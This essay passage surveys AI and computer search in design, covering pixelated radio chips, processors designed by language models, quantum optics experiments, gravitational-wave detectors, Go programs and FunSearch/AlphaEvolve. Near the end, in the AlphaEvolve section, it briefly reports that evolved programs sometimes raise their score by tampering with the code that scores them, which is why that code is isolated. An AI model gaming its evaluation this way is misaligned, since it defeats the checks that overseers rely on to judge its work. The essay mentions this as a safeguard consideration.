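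One of Chenna and Hashemi's designs is a power combiner, which merges the output of two amplifiers. Its score is its lowest transmission between 20 and 120 gigahertz, so a layout can't make up for weak transmission at 60 gigahertz with strong transmission at 30. They required the layout to be symmetrical, so that it treats both amplifiers equally, and surrounded it with a fixed metal ring. Where two pixels touched only at a corner, which factories don't allow, they made one overlap the other. Textbook designs put a solid sheet of metal under some passives but not others, so they let the search add one here if that helped.

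The method is a little less autonomous than Gruet says. Chenna and Hashemi write that the quality of a result depends on the algorithm, its settings and the starting layout, and that people usually arrive at these through "ad hoc, problem-specific, on-the-fly adjustments".

Their estimate of several decades also depends on computing power, and they had fewer than 100 processor threads. Other groups have used machine learning on more than one layer. *AI-Assisted Template-Seeded Pixelated Design for Multi-Metal-Layer High-Coupling EM Structures* describes an emulator for two metal layers, trained on layouts that start from human templates. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) presents a model that generates multilayer layouts directly. Two layers are far fewer than seven, though, and fully simulating each candidate avoids emulator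 errors.

### How good are the chips?

The Princeton group's best-documented chip is a power amplifier that predates the *Nature Communications* paper. Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, measured it from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Across that band it delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts at full power. Its power-added efficiency, which is the radio power it adds as a share of the electrical power it consumes, was 16 to 24.7%.

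USC's amplifiers, which Tower Semiconductor made with its standard process, reached over 30% efficiency, according to Gruet. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026), a preprint from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports a peak efficiency of 51 to 63% at much lower frequencies, from 1.9 to 2.5 gigahertz. That design also came from an emulator and an evolutionary algorithm. The three can't be fairly ranked by these percentages, because efficiency gets harder to achieve as the frequency rises and the band widens, and the Chalmers figure uses a definition that gives a higher number by ignoring the radio power going in.

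All three results are from physical chips or circuits, so the designs worked outside the simulator. It is less clear whether they beat the best human designs. According to Toohey's summary of the *Spectrum* article, the Princeton prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says that Chenna's designs go beyond anything he could produce himself. Chenna and Hashemi are more specific about combiners, saying that existing wideband ones usually take up a lot of the chip and lose more than 1 decibel (about a fifth of the power).

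These are expert opinions, but they all come from people who made the chips. SciTechDaily says that the Princeton designs consistently outperform traditional ones, but it doesn't name a traditional design. None of these accounts describes a measured comparison like the one between the ST5 wire and the contractor's helix. The bandwidth claim seems the safest, because a range of 30 to 94 gigahertz is impressive whoever designed the amplifier. Claims to outperform human designs on every measure at once need a comparison with a named human design, made in a similar factory process and covering a similar band.

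In August 2026, Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported that AI had designed three chip components up to 500 times smaller. They are for photonic chips, which process light rather than radio signals, and they aren't from Princeton or USC. The article's picture, which shows wavelength splitters, mode sorters and mirrors, is credited to Tony Bi of MPL, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, so the components presumably come from there. The headline compares them with "what engineers could ever imagine", which can't be measured. The article says that researchers *shrank* the components, so the baseline is presumably existing components that do the same job. "Up to" means that 500 is the most favourable comparison.

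### What people can't understand about them

Sengupta's full remark was that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". They still follow the known equations that govern radio waves around any piece of metal, and a simulator can calculate the current in every pixel.

People can't explain these chips in the terms engineers use to design circuits, such as that one strip acts as an inductor, a block acts as a capacitor, and a longer strip would lower the frequency. Engineers can therefore confirm that a chip works but can't tell which pixels matter. Chenna told Gruet that the USC group currently has no explanation for why its geometries work, and Hashemi said much the same.

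In a comment on the SciTechDaily article, a reader called Gary asked how designs that need human oversight can make anyone more productive if humans can't understand them. It's a good question, because Sengupta says in the article that the AI sometimes produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct. Designers can easily find a fault by simulating or measuring the chip and seeing that it misses its target, but correcting it is much harder if nobody knows what each part does.

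In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) note that how these structures work "has received little study", so "cannot understand" may partly have meant that few people had tried. They gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as grids of text characters, along with the simulated properties of straight lines and a few simple shapes. Claude had no calculator, simulator or other tools. It had to work out an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave like the metal, and use it to predict the layout's response.

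Claude traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. It described one, designed by an evolutionary algorithm for 40 gigahertz, as a ladder of components that lowers the impedance in steps, followed by an inductor. It also concluded that the unconnected islands of metal had no effect. On the eight evolved layouts, its impedance predictions had an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time. Its numbers were less reliable than its descriptions. It placed features about 16% too low in frequency and misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40-gigahertz designs.

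Claude could describe every evolved layout mainly as a chain of components, which is how textbooks teach engineers to build these networks. A pattern that looks random may therefore be a fairly ordinary circuit. However, most of Claude's error came from the circuits it proposed and not from its arithmetic, so it may have forced some layouts into a familiar form. The layouts also had a single layer, so USC's multilayer designs may not be as easy to read.

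Work at USC gives another reason to think that much of the strangeness is accidental. Chenna and Hashemi could generate several different filter layouts with nearly the same performance. If many patterns work equally well, the details of any one depend a lot on which pixels the program happened to flip first. Chenna and Hashemi suggest using this variety to protect a design from copying, and it helps if nobody can understand the chip's layout.

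If a chip comes back from the factory with its response shifted, there is no established method for finding out what went wrong, according to Zhou and Sengupta. NASA's engineers could try again by bending another piece of wire, but a chip designer has to wait through a long manufacturing cycle and pay for an expensive new set of masks, the stencils that define each layer. *Top-Metal-Only RFIC Retargeting* proposes keeping all the lower layers and redesigning only the top metal, which makes another attempt cheaper but doesn't help the designer find out why the last one failed.

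Equivalent circuits might help with that. Zhou and Sengupta also gave Claude seven evolved layouts that missed their specifications in simulation. For each layout, Claude could request five simulations and change at most 12 of the 324 tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. That is promising, but the test didn't cover faulty chips that the simulator had predicted would work, which a designer may also have to fix.

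### Processors designed by language models

Some recent searches use language models to design processors. The candidates are pieces of code that describe how part of a processor should behave, and the model rewrites them. Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, did this at Carnegie Mellon University for three parts of a processor whose job is to avoid waiting:

- A prefetcher guesses which data the program will need next and loads it early.
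- A cache replacement policy decides what to throw out when the processor's fast memory is full.
- A branch predictor guesses which way the program will go at each "if".

People supply a starting design, a prompt, a score, a set of recorded programs for testing, and limits on area and power. After each simulation, the result goes into the model's next prompt. Without those limits, a search can gain speed just by adding hardware.

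The comparison with human work is much cleaner here than for the radio chips because the evolved and published designs ran the same recorded programs in the same simulator. The better of the two evolved prefetchers made a single core 4.9% faster than the strongest published design did, and four cores 6.7% faster. For cache replacement, the gains were 1.4% and 1.7%. The branch predictor was instead designed for performance per watt. It kept 97.6% of the performance of a leading human design in about a tenth of the area, but used only 4.6% less power.

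These gains are useful but not very weird. Kypriotis and colleagues found that the search mostly combined well-established mechanisms. Both prefetchers, for example, use a controller to coordinate several known prediction methods. The search moved furthest from its starting point in cache replacement. It began with a policy that discards the data that has gone unused the longest, and arrived at one that keeps the data whose loss would delay the processor the most. Researchers had already proposed taking that delay into account, so here too the novelty was in how the design combined its parts.

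This fits Franceschelli and Musolesi's view that language-model agents can combine and explore but not change the rules. The difference from the radio chips probably also has a simpler cause. Random pixel flips are not guided by what engineers usually do, whereas the language model had learned from decades of published processor designs, and people gave it a human design to start from. The result is less surprising but easier to work with, because an architect can recognise the parts.

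Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, had its AI agents work without a starting design. In November 2026 it announced Frostbite, a processor that the agents designed largely on their own, down to the chip layout. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them for tuning. The agents read research papers and chose interaction nets, a 1990 idea that treats a program as a web of connected nodes. The program runs by rewriting pairs of nodes, and many rewrites can happen at once because they never interfere with each other.

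The team deleted their first specification, which was 141 pages long, when a circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Later versions gained a feature that nobody had asked for. The processor consists of small tiles, and an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour, or switches itself off if there is none to take. Programmers have used a similar method, called "work stealing", for decades. But basing a whole processor on interaction nets departs much further from normal practice than anything in *Agentic Architect*.

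By the company's figures, four Frostbite tiles are on average 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional core. The advantage was 6.02 times on the ten programs that the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 times on the other 15. The lower number is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs, though people also chose those 15, and a different selection could give a different result. The conventional core was a simple one, like those that phones use for background tasks, and TechSpot says the company won't name it for legal reasons. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite yet, so all the power figures come from models. It can't run existing software, and users will have to write programs in a new language called Vine.

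## Physics experiments designed by computer

Designing a physics experiment is much like designing a radio chip, in that someone chooses parts, arranges them, and uses known equations to predict the result. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna, began using a program to do this with crystals, mirrors and holograms on a virtual table. He later joined two physicists from LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, to design kilometre-sized detectors in a similar way. Several laboratories have built experiments from the first project, but the detectors have so far only been simulated.

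### The toolbox and the test

Two photons (particles of light) are entangled when they share a single quantum state. Neither has a definite colour until someone measures it, but if one turns out red, so does the other. If the pair can be red-red or green-green, the entanglement has two dimensions, and a third possible matching colour adds a third dimension. With more photons, the number of dimensions can differ from one photon to the next. Suppose three photons can give the readings 000, 101, 210 or 311. The first photon has four possible values and the others have two each, so physicists describe the entanglement as (4,2,2).

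Theorists had described many such states that nobody knew how to make. Krenn's program, Melvin, looked for ways to make them by trying arrangements of equipment at random. Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, describe how it works. Two crystals, which occasionally turn laser light into pairs of entangled photons, feed four paths, and two more paths start out empty. The toolbox contains mirrors, half-transparent mirrors called beam splitters, prisms, holograms, and devices that sort photons with even values from those with odd ones. (The value is really the photon's orbital angular momentum, which describes how the light wave twists. Krenn uses colours to explain it.)

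The program represents each optical part as a rule for rewriting symbols. A hologram, for example, might turn "photon in path a with value 2" into "photon in path a with value 5". The program places parts in the paths, in one of about 10<sup>15</sup> possible arrangements, then applies their rules in sequence to calculate the exact final state.

The program then tests the design using only the cases in which one photon arrives in each of four paths. One of the four photons serves as a trigger, and the program calculates the three dimension numbers for the rest. If all three photons are entangled and every term in the state has equal weight, the program removes unnecessary parts from the design and reports the result.

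A design either passes or fails this test, so the result doesn't show whether an arrangement almost worked. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) therefore describes Melvin as heavily based on random search. The search is more than guesswork because the program can add a useful arrangement to its toolbox as a single new part and use it to build bigger ones.

Krenn and colleagues measured how much the rule helped on a second task, which was to find equipment that moves a photon through a cycle of values, such as 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. In 250 hours without the rule, the program found no three-step or eight-step cycles. With it, the program found three-step cycles in an average of 90 minutes and eight-step cycles in three and a half hours.

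On the entanglement task, the program ran on a laptop for about 150 hours and found 51 experiments, each producing a different kind of entanglement. One was the first practical design for a three-valued Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger (GHZ) state, in which three photons always have the same one of three values. Some of the methods were new to the researchers. For instance, the toolbox had no filter for dimming a beam, so the program used beam splitters to discard half the light.

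### Ten dimensions where nine should fit

Krenn had given the program two crystals, each able to make pairs with three matching colours. Two such pairs can combine in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, so Krenn thought the resulting state could have at most nine dimensions. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that the program ran for a week and found a state with ten.

The figure of nine assumes that each crystal produces one pair. But one crystal can also produce two pairs while the other produces none, and the detectors register four photons either way. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) explain in *Entanglement by Path Identity* that the ten-dimensional design used all three possibilities at once: one pair from each crystal, both pairs from the first, or both pairs from the second.

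For this to work, nothing in the experiment may reveal which crystal the photons came from. The program had arranged the paths so that photons from either crystal could end up on the same routes. When nothing records which of several things happened, quantum mechanics keeps all of them as parts of one state, just as it keeps "both red" and "both green". The source of the photons therefore became another property to entangle, alongside colour. Two pairs from the same crystal can combine in six ways (three with matching colours and three mixed), so the crystals supply 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 combinations. The rest of the equipment determines which of these reach the detectors, and in what form.

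Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to see this. They also realised that the trick was old. In 1991 Xingyu Zou, Lijun Wang and Leonard Mandel had set up two crystals so that one photon of each pair left along the same path whichever crystal produced it. This made it impossible to tell where the pair had started, so the other photon was in two paths at once. Krenn hadn't known about this experiment, but Zeilinger had co-written papers on closely related effects in 1994 and 1995. The program's design counts as a weird solution because even Zeilinger needed days to recognise the idea in it.

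### From one design to a technique

The design that surprised Krenn was too cluttered to show the principle, so the group used the program to simplify it. First they explicitly allowed several crystals with overlapping paths and removed the beam splitters. The program still found high-dimensional states. Then they restricted the program to two dimensions, and it produced a layout simple enough for them to see the general rule.

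They called the technique path identity. In its simplest four-photon form, crystals 1 and 2 make pairs of horizontally polarised photons, and crystals 3 and 4 make vertically polarised pairs. None of these pairs is initially entangled. The crystals share four output paths, each leading to a detector, and all four detectors can click together only if 1 and 2 both produce pairs, or if 3 and 4 both do. If 1 and 3 produce pairs instead, one path gets two photons and another gets none. Since nothing shows which of the two combinations produced the four clicks, the photons end up in a state that is all horizontal and all vertical at once.

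The paper thanks Melvin for investigating 100 million experiments, and Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the co-authors had invented its theoretical idea. That is generous to the program, which supplied one working example. People recognized the general idea behind the example and worked out its other uses.

### Experiments as graphs

While counting the ways to combine photon sources, the group got the numbers 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found a match in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger (2017) described the connection in *Quantum Experiments and Graphs*. Each photon path is a point, and each crystal is a line joining the two paths it feeds. All the detectors click together when the crystals that fired form a "perfect matching", a set of lines that touches every point exactly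 once. Each perfect matching gives one term of the quantum state.

The graphs immediately revealed a mistake. The path identity paper had said that the method could produce GHZ states of six photons with up to five values. But the graph for the three-valued version has four perfect matchings instead of three, because one line from each layer of crystals can combine to form an extra matching. This adds an unwanted term to the state. The problem doesn't arise with four photons, because an extra matching needs at least three lines and a perfect matching of four points has only two. Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger used an argument posted on the website MathOverflow to show that these set-ups could make three-valued GHZ states of four photons, but only two-valued ones for any larger number.

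That proof left a loophole, because in a real experiment unwanted terms can sometimes cancel each other out. For nine years, nobody knew whether such cancellation could make the bigger states possible. In April 2026 AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with a proof checker, proved that no such set-up works if there are at least as many values as photons. Krenn, Firsching and colleagues (2026) describe how the question was settled in *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States*.

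The argument turned out to be simple. With four photons and four values, photon 1 has only three possible partners, and each partner can rule out at most one value, so at least one value is left over. That value can be used to construct a measurement result that a true GHZ state sometimes gives but the set-up never can. In September Rishi Rajasekaran, working with AI coding tools, proved the whole conjecture. A computer has checked that proof too, but Krenn and colleagues list it as not yet "human-digested", meaning nobody has turned it into an argument people can follow.

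Graphs also gave Krenn's group a better way to search. Melvin had to add and remove whole parts, but a line in a graph can carry a weight that changes smoothly. A program can therefore start with every possible line and adjust all the weights at once towards the desired state. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) introduced PyTheus, the group's software for this.

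One of its designs was for entanglement swapping, in which two photons that have never interacted become entangled. Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 1993, starting from two entangled pairs and jointly measuring one photon from each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked the software for the best method and got a layout that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn was sure it was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis confirmed it. The design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used an idea from multiphoton interference, another area of optics. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

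It is one of many computer-designed experiments that physicists have carried out in the laboratory. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review of the field, cites six papers on such experiments, and *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* reports a dozen new experiments in several laboratories. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a test of path identity itself, and several groups have since observed effects that the graphs predicted. The simulations were unlikely to mislead because the equations for a beam splitter or a hologram are well known and Melvin's calculations were exact. The equations' omissions are mostly practical problems, such as imperfect alignment and lost photons.

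### A grid that contains almost any detector

LIGO's detectors are a much bigger version of the same kind of equipment. A laser beam splits in two, and each half bounces back and forth along a four-kilometre arm. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which slightly alters the light that comes out. Physicists spent decades refining this layout but tried very few others. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting the choice of how reflective each mirror is.

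In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari started from one general layout instead of choosing among layouts one by one. This layout, which they call a quasi-universal interferometer, is a square grid of cells. Each cell has either a beam splitter or a one-way device for light, with a mirror on each of its four sides. Lasers or specially prepared quantum light can enter from three edges of the grid, and a detector sits at the fourth. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including the mirrors' transparency and the distances between parts, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

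A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect. A program can therefore turn the same grid into very different detectors, including LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, by making some mirrors transparent and others reflective. This is the same approach as starting with every possible line in a graph, and it lets the program change the layout by adjusting settings.

The optimiser, called Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of grids, most of them random at first. A thousand copies of the program run in parallel. Each picks a grid from the pool, favouring the better ones, adds a little noise to its numbers, and then changes them step by step in whichever direction improves the score. A result that beats the original replaces it in the pool. Other programs remove parts that make no difference and add the simplified versions to the pool. Urania uses no neural network, and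 its step-by-step method dates from 1970. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor. Scores tended to stay flat for long stretches and then jump when the search reached a new kind of design.

The score combines the detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies with penalties for sending more light through a mirror or into the detector than either can take. When the score used fewer frequencies, the search found detectors that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and useless in between.

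Krenn and colleagues ran searches for four main scientific targets. To compare layouts fairly, they first used an optimiser to retune more than 50 settings of the Voyager design for each target. The figures below show the greatest improvement over the retuned design.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs found | Greatest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
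| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

The group published the designs online as the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. It usually gives the total as 50, though the counts for the four targets add up to 59.

### The three-kilometre ring

Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, told Quanta Magazine that the first designs looked like "alien things". They had no symmetry, and Adhikari would have called them ridiculous if a student had proposed them. Even after cleaning up the designs, the group took months to understand what they did.

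The strangest feature was an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulates between the main instrument and the detector. The corresponding part in the preprint's general-purpose design is a three-kilometre "filter cavity", which reduces noise caused by the laser itself. The number of photons in the beam fluctuates at random, so the beam pushes on the mirrors unevenly and shakes them. The returning light carries traces of both the fluctuations and the shaking. Passing this light through a suitable cavity, which treats each frequency differently, lets the detector measure a combination in which the two largely cancel.

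Adhikari's team realised that Russian physicists had worked out the principles decades earlier, but nobody had pursued them in an experiment. Krenn and colleagues compare the design to "variational readout", a scheme that Jeff Kimble and colleagues described for gravitational-wave detectors in 2001. The one difference in the program's version is that a small part of the light leaks from the cavity back into the main instrument, which increases the detector's sensitivity at 30 hertz by another factor of 1.4.

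### How much of the gain is real

All of these gains are simulated, and nobody appears to have built a Urania design as of late 2026. The largest gains in the table apply only at the most favourable frequencies. Across the whole supernova range, the best design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the retuned Voyager. It should still detect about four times as many events, because it can detect them 1.6 times as far away and so covers about four times the volume of space. For neutron-star mergers, the average gain is a factor of 4.1, which multiplies the volume by almost 70.

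The comparisons include quantum noise and laser noise but mostly leave out thermal noise, the tiny jitter of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities, so they raised the minimum cavity length from ten centimetres to five metres and ran the optimisation again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings than Voyager's to get the full benefit at low frequencies, and some of the others rely on mirrors weighing only ten grams. The group also says it will be critical to study whether anyone could keep such instruments under control.

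Adhikari's own estimate is much lower than the figures in the table. He told Quanta that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had these insights. By the same reasoning about volume, it would have detected roughly a third to a half more events, which is probably a better guide to the ring's practical benefit than the factor of 4.2.

*Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) also stayed in simulation. The researchers trained an emulator to stand in for the slow simulator, as the Princeton group did for radio chips. This was hard because adjusting a single part can change a detector's sensitivity by up to ten orders of magnitude. They generated designs with the emulator, checked them with the real simulator, added the results to the training data and repeated. For a three-by-three grid, this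 took about three and a half hours to reach a sensitivity that the old method took 32 hours to reach. A faster search makes it easier to include more kinds of noise, but it doesn't bring a detector any closer to being built.

### Rediscovery or invention

Both programs came up with ideas that were already in the literature. Mandel's group had shown in 1991 how to hide a photon's source, and theorists had described the principle behind the ring long before Urania used it. Most of Urania's designs also place a laser at each arm instead of a single one at the corner, an arrangement similar to one that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, published in 1983.

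The programs can't have copied these discoveries, because neither had access to any papers. They had only parts, equations and a score.

Physicists had applied Mandel's trick to imaging and spectroscopy, but Krenn and colleagues write that nobody had investigated it as a way to create entanglement. They qualify this by noting that a common source of entangled photons, with two crystals one behind the other, is the simplest case of path identity. Physicists had been using it since the 1990s without seeing that it belonged to a much larger family. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity: The awakening of a sleeping beauty* is a 2021 review.

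Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics expert at the University of Toronto, told Quanta that anything new the program finds is something that thousands of people working on LIGO failed to think of. That seems a little too strong for the ring, because the theory behind it had already been published. The LIGO researchers had missed that it was worth the trouble in a real detector. People can easily overlook a published idea if it's obscure or looks impractical, but a program that scores designs by sensitivity doesn't reject them for those reasons.

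Some of the results do go beyond the literature, including the leak from the filter cavity. Another is the supernova design's use of light pressure on ten-gram mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues call this a new generalisation of the "optical spring", which physicists had previously applied only to LIGO's standard layout. These results are new combinations and extensions of known effects. Both simulators contain only physics that people already understood, so the searches could find new uses for it but not new laws.

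### The work left to people

Krenn and Adhikari both report that the searches needed little attention. Krenn left Melvin alone for a week, and nobody steered it towards ten dimensions. By the standard used here, Melvin found the ten-dimensional design on its own, with a toolbox and a test that Krenn had written.

Urania needed more human adjustment between runs. People had to add frequencies to the score when the search exploited gaps between the scored frequencies, and lengthen the cavities when the thermal noise was too high. They also simplified the best designs by hand, replacing sections of the grid with an equivalent laser or a single mirror. For the neutron-star design, they gave up half the sensitivity to get a layout that was easier to build.

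In Quanta's article, Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, says of AI in physics generally that humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting". That is slightly misleading for these two projects, because most of the human work came after the search had finished. People had to find out why a design worked before they could trust it or use the idea elsewhere. With path identity, that effort led to a general technique, a link to graph theory and a series of laboratory experiments. With Urania, it has barely started. Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail, and the rest are in the online collection for anyone who wants to try to explain them.

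## Go moves and algorithms, where the simulator is exact

A simulated game of Go is exact because the rules define the game completely, whereas a simulated gravitational-wave detector can leave out physical effects such as thermal noise. A computer can also check a mathematical construction or proof step by step without modeling a physical object. This makes games and algorithms the easiest places to test whether a search can find something weird and good, because a high score for a candidate that specialists think is absurd can't result from faulty physics.

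### Move 37

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the project, says in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Farther from the edge, the move normally gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

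Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office when the move appeared, and he stopped talking. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, recalls that they spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won that game, and it won the match four games to one.

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a look-ahead search. DeepMind had trained the first network on about 30 million positions from games between people, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play each legal move. The second network estimated who was winning. Before each move, AlphaGo tried out many thousands of continuations, and it picked the first move of each by adding two numbers:

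average result so far + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

P is the probability that a person would play the move, T is the number of continuations tried from this position, N is how many of them began with the move, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1, a natural move has P = 0.3, and an odd move that a person would play once in 10,000 games has P = 0.0001. After 100 continuations, half of them spent on the natural move, that move's bonus is 0.3 × 10 / 51, or about 0.06. The odd move, still untried, has a bonus of 0.001. After 100,000 continuations, again with half on the natural move, the natural move's bonus has fallen to 0.002 and the odd move's has risen to 0.03. The program therefore starts with the moves people usually play, but human habit matters less the longer it searches. Once it has tried the odd move, whether it tries it again depends on the results of the continuations.

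DeepMind's team reported that AlphaGo had estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would play Move 37. A program trained to predict human moves produced this figure before anybody reacted to the move, so unlike most evidence of surprise, it doesn't depend on anybody's memory.

One win doesn't prove that Move 37 was the best move available, though. The rules of Go are exact, but AlphaGo could only estimate who was ahead in an unfinished game, and its estimate could be badly wrong. In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move was one to which AlphaGo had also assigned a probability of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's estimates were wrong for several moves afterwards, and it lost the game.

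### Corner sequences without human games

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was a cleaner test of what a program could find on its own. DeepMind published it in 2017. It began with only the rules and random play, used the look-ahead search to pick moves against itself, and trained a single network to predict those moves and the winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

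Go players have refined standard corner sequences, called joseki, over centuries. Silver says that during a 40-day training run AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people play, and later dropped some in favour of its own. "All" is probably an overstatement, since the published paper shows only a few. Professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's replacements, which Silver says have become the norm in top competitions.

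The program rediscovered human sequences without having seen any, which is good evidence that they were not arbitrary. But it later moved on to other sequences. People had apparently settled on moves that were hard to improve by small changes, and treated them as finished.

A program that has only played itself can still have large gaps in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, a strong program similar in design to AlphaGo Zero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even though it was a poor player by ordinary standards, and people could learn its trick. So an exact simulator doesn't guarantee that a strategy will work against everybody, because training only tests the strategy against particular opponents.

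Opponents matter even more in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between seven European powers. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program from Meta for the version in which players can't talk. When it played Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and left its border with France weak. The people playing France usually didn't attack, because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, copied some of the program's other habits but not this opening. He thinks the opening would probably improve his average score, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. The program simply maximised its average score. The rules of Diplomacy are exact too, but the opening works only if France doesn't attack.

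### How professionals changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the effect on human players in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used a superhuman Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves the program would have chosen, which required simulating 58 billion positions. They scored each decision by the difference in the estimated chance of winning between the two moves.

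Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Lanctot credits the improvement to the programs' creative moves. Shin and colleagues say more cautiously that the programs may have encouraged players to leave traditional strategies. A Go program judged the decisions, so "better" partly means "closer to what a program would play". This isn't a serious problem, because the programs are much stronger than people.

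In poker, the program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that good players had ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who went all in for no reason. Overbets are very effective when used with the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs, and they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

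### Programs evolved by language models

In December 2023 DeepMind announced FunSearch, which applied evolutionary search to mathematics by having a language model rewrite short programs. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a set among them. Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features. With eight features there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 cards, and before FunSearch the largest known collection without a set had 496.

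The researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. FunSearch wrote the function that calculates the priority. At each step, it gave the language model two of the better versions so far and prompted it for an improved one, then ran the new version and counted the cards collected. One of these functions produced a collection of 512 cards.

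Checking the result is easy. Any two cards have exactly one third card that completes a set, and 512 cards make 130,816 pairs. A computer can confirm in well under a second that none of the third cards is in the collection. Because the checker rejected its mistakes, the language model could be wrong most of the time without doing any harm. The result was also a short program, not just a list of cards, so people could read it. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the evolved code, restricted the search to symmetrical answers, and found better ones.

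DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, succeeded FunSearch. It used stronger language models and could rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and the schoolbook method needs 64. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several areas of mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Evolved programs sometimes raise their score by interfering with the code that scores them, so that code has to run where they can't change it.

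By late 2026, language models were writing complete proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. One manuscript gives a method for multiplying large *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, where the best exponent in 2024 was about 2.37. Unlike the collections of surprising stories, this release can be compared with the total number of problems attempted. Fortnow reports that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300.

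### Choosing the score for a puzzle solver

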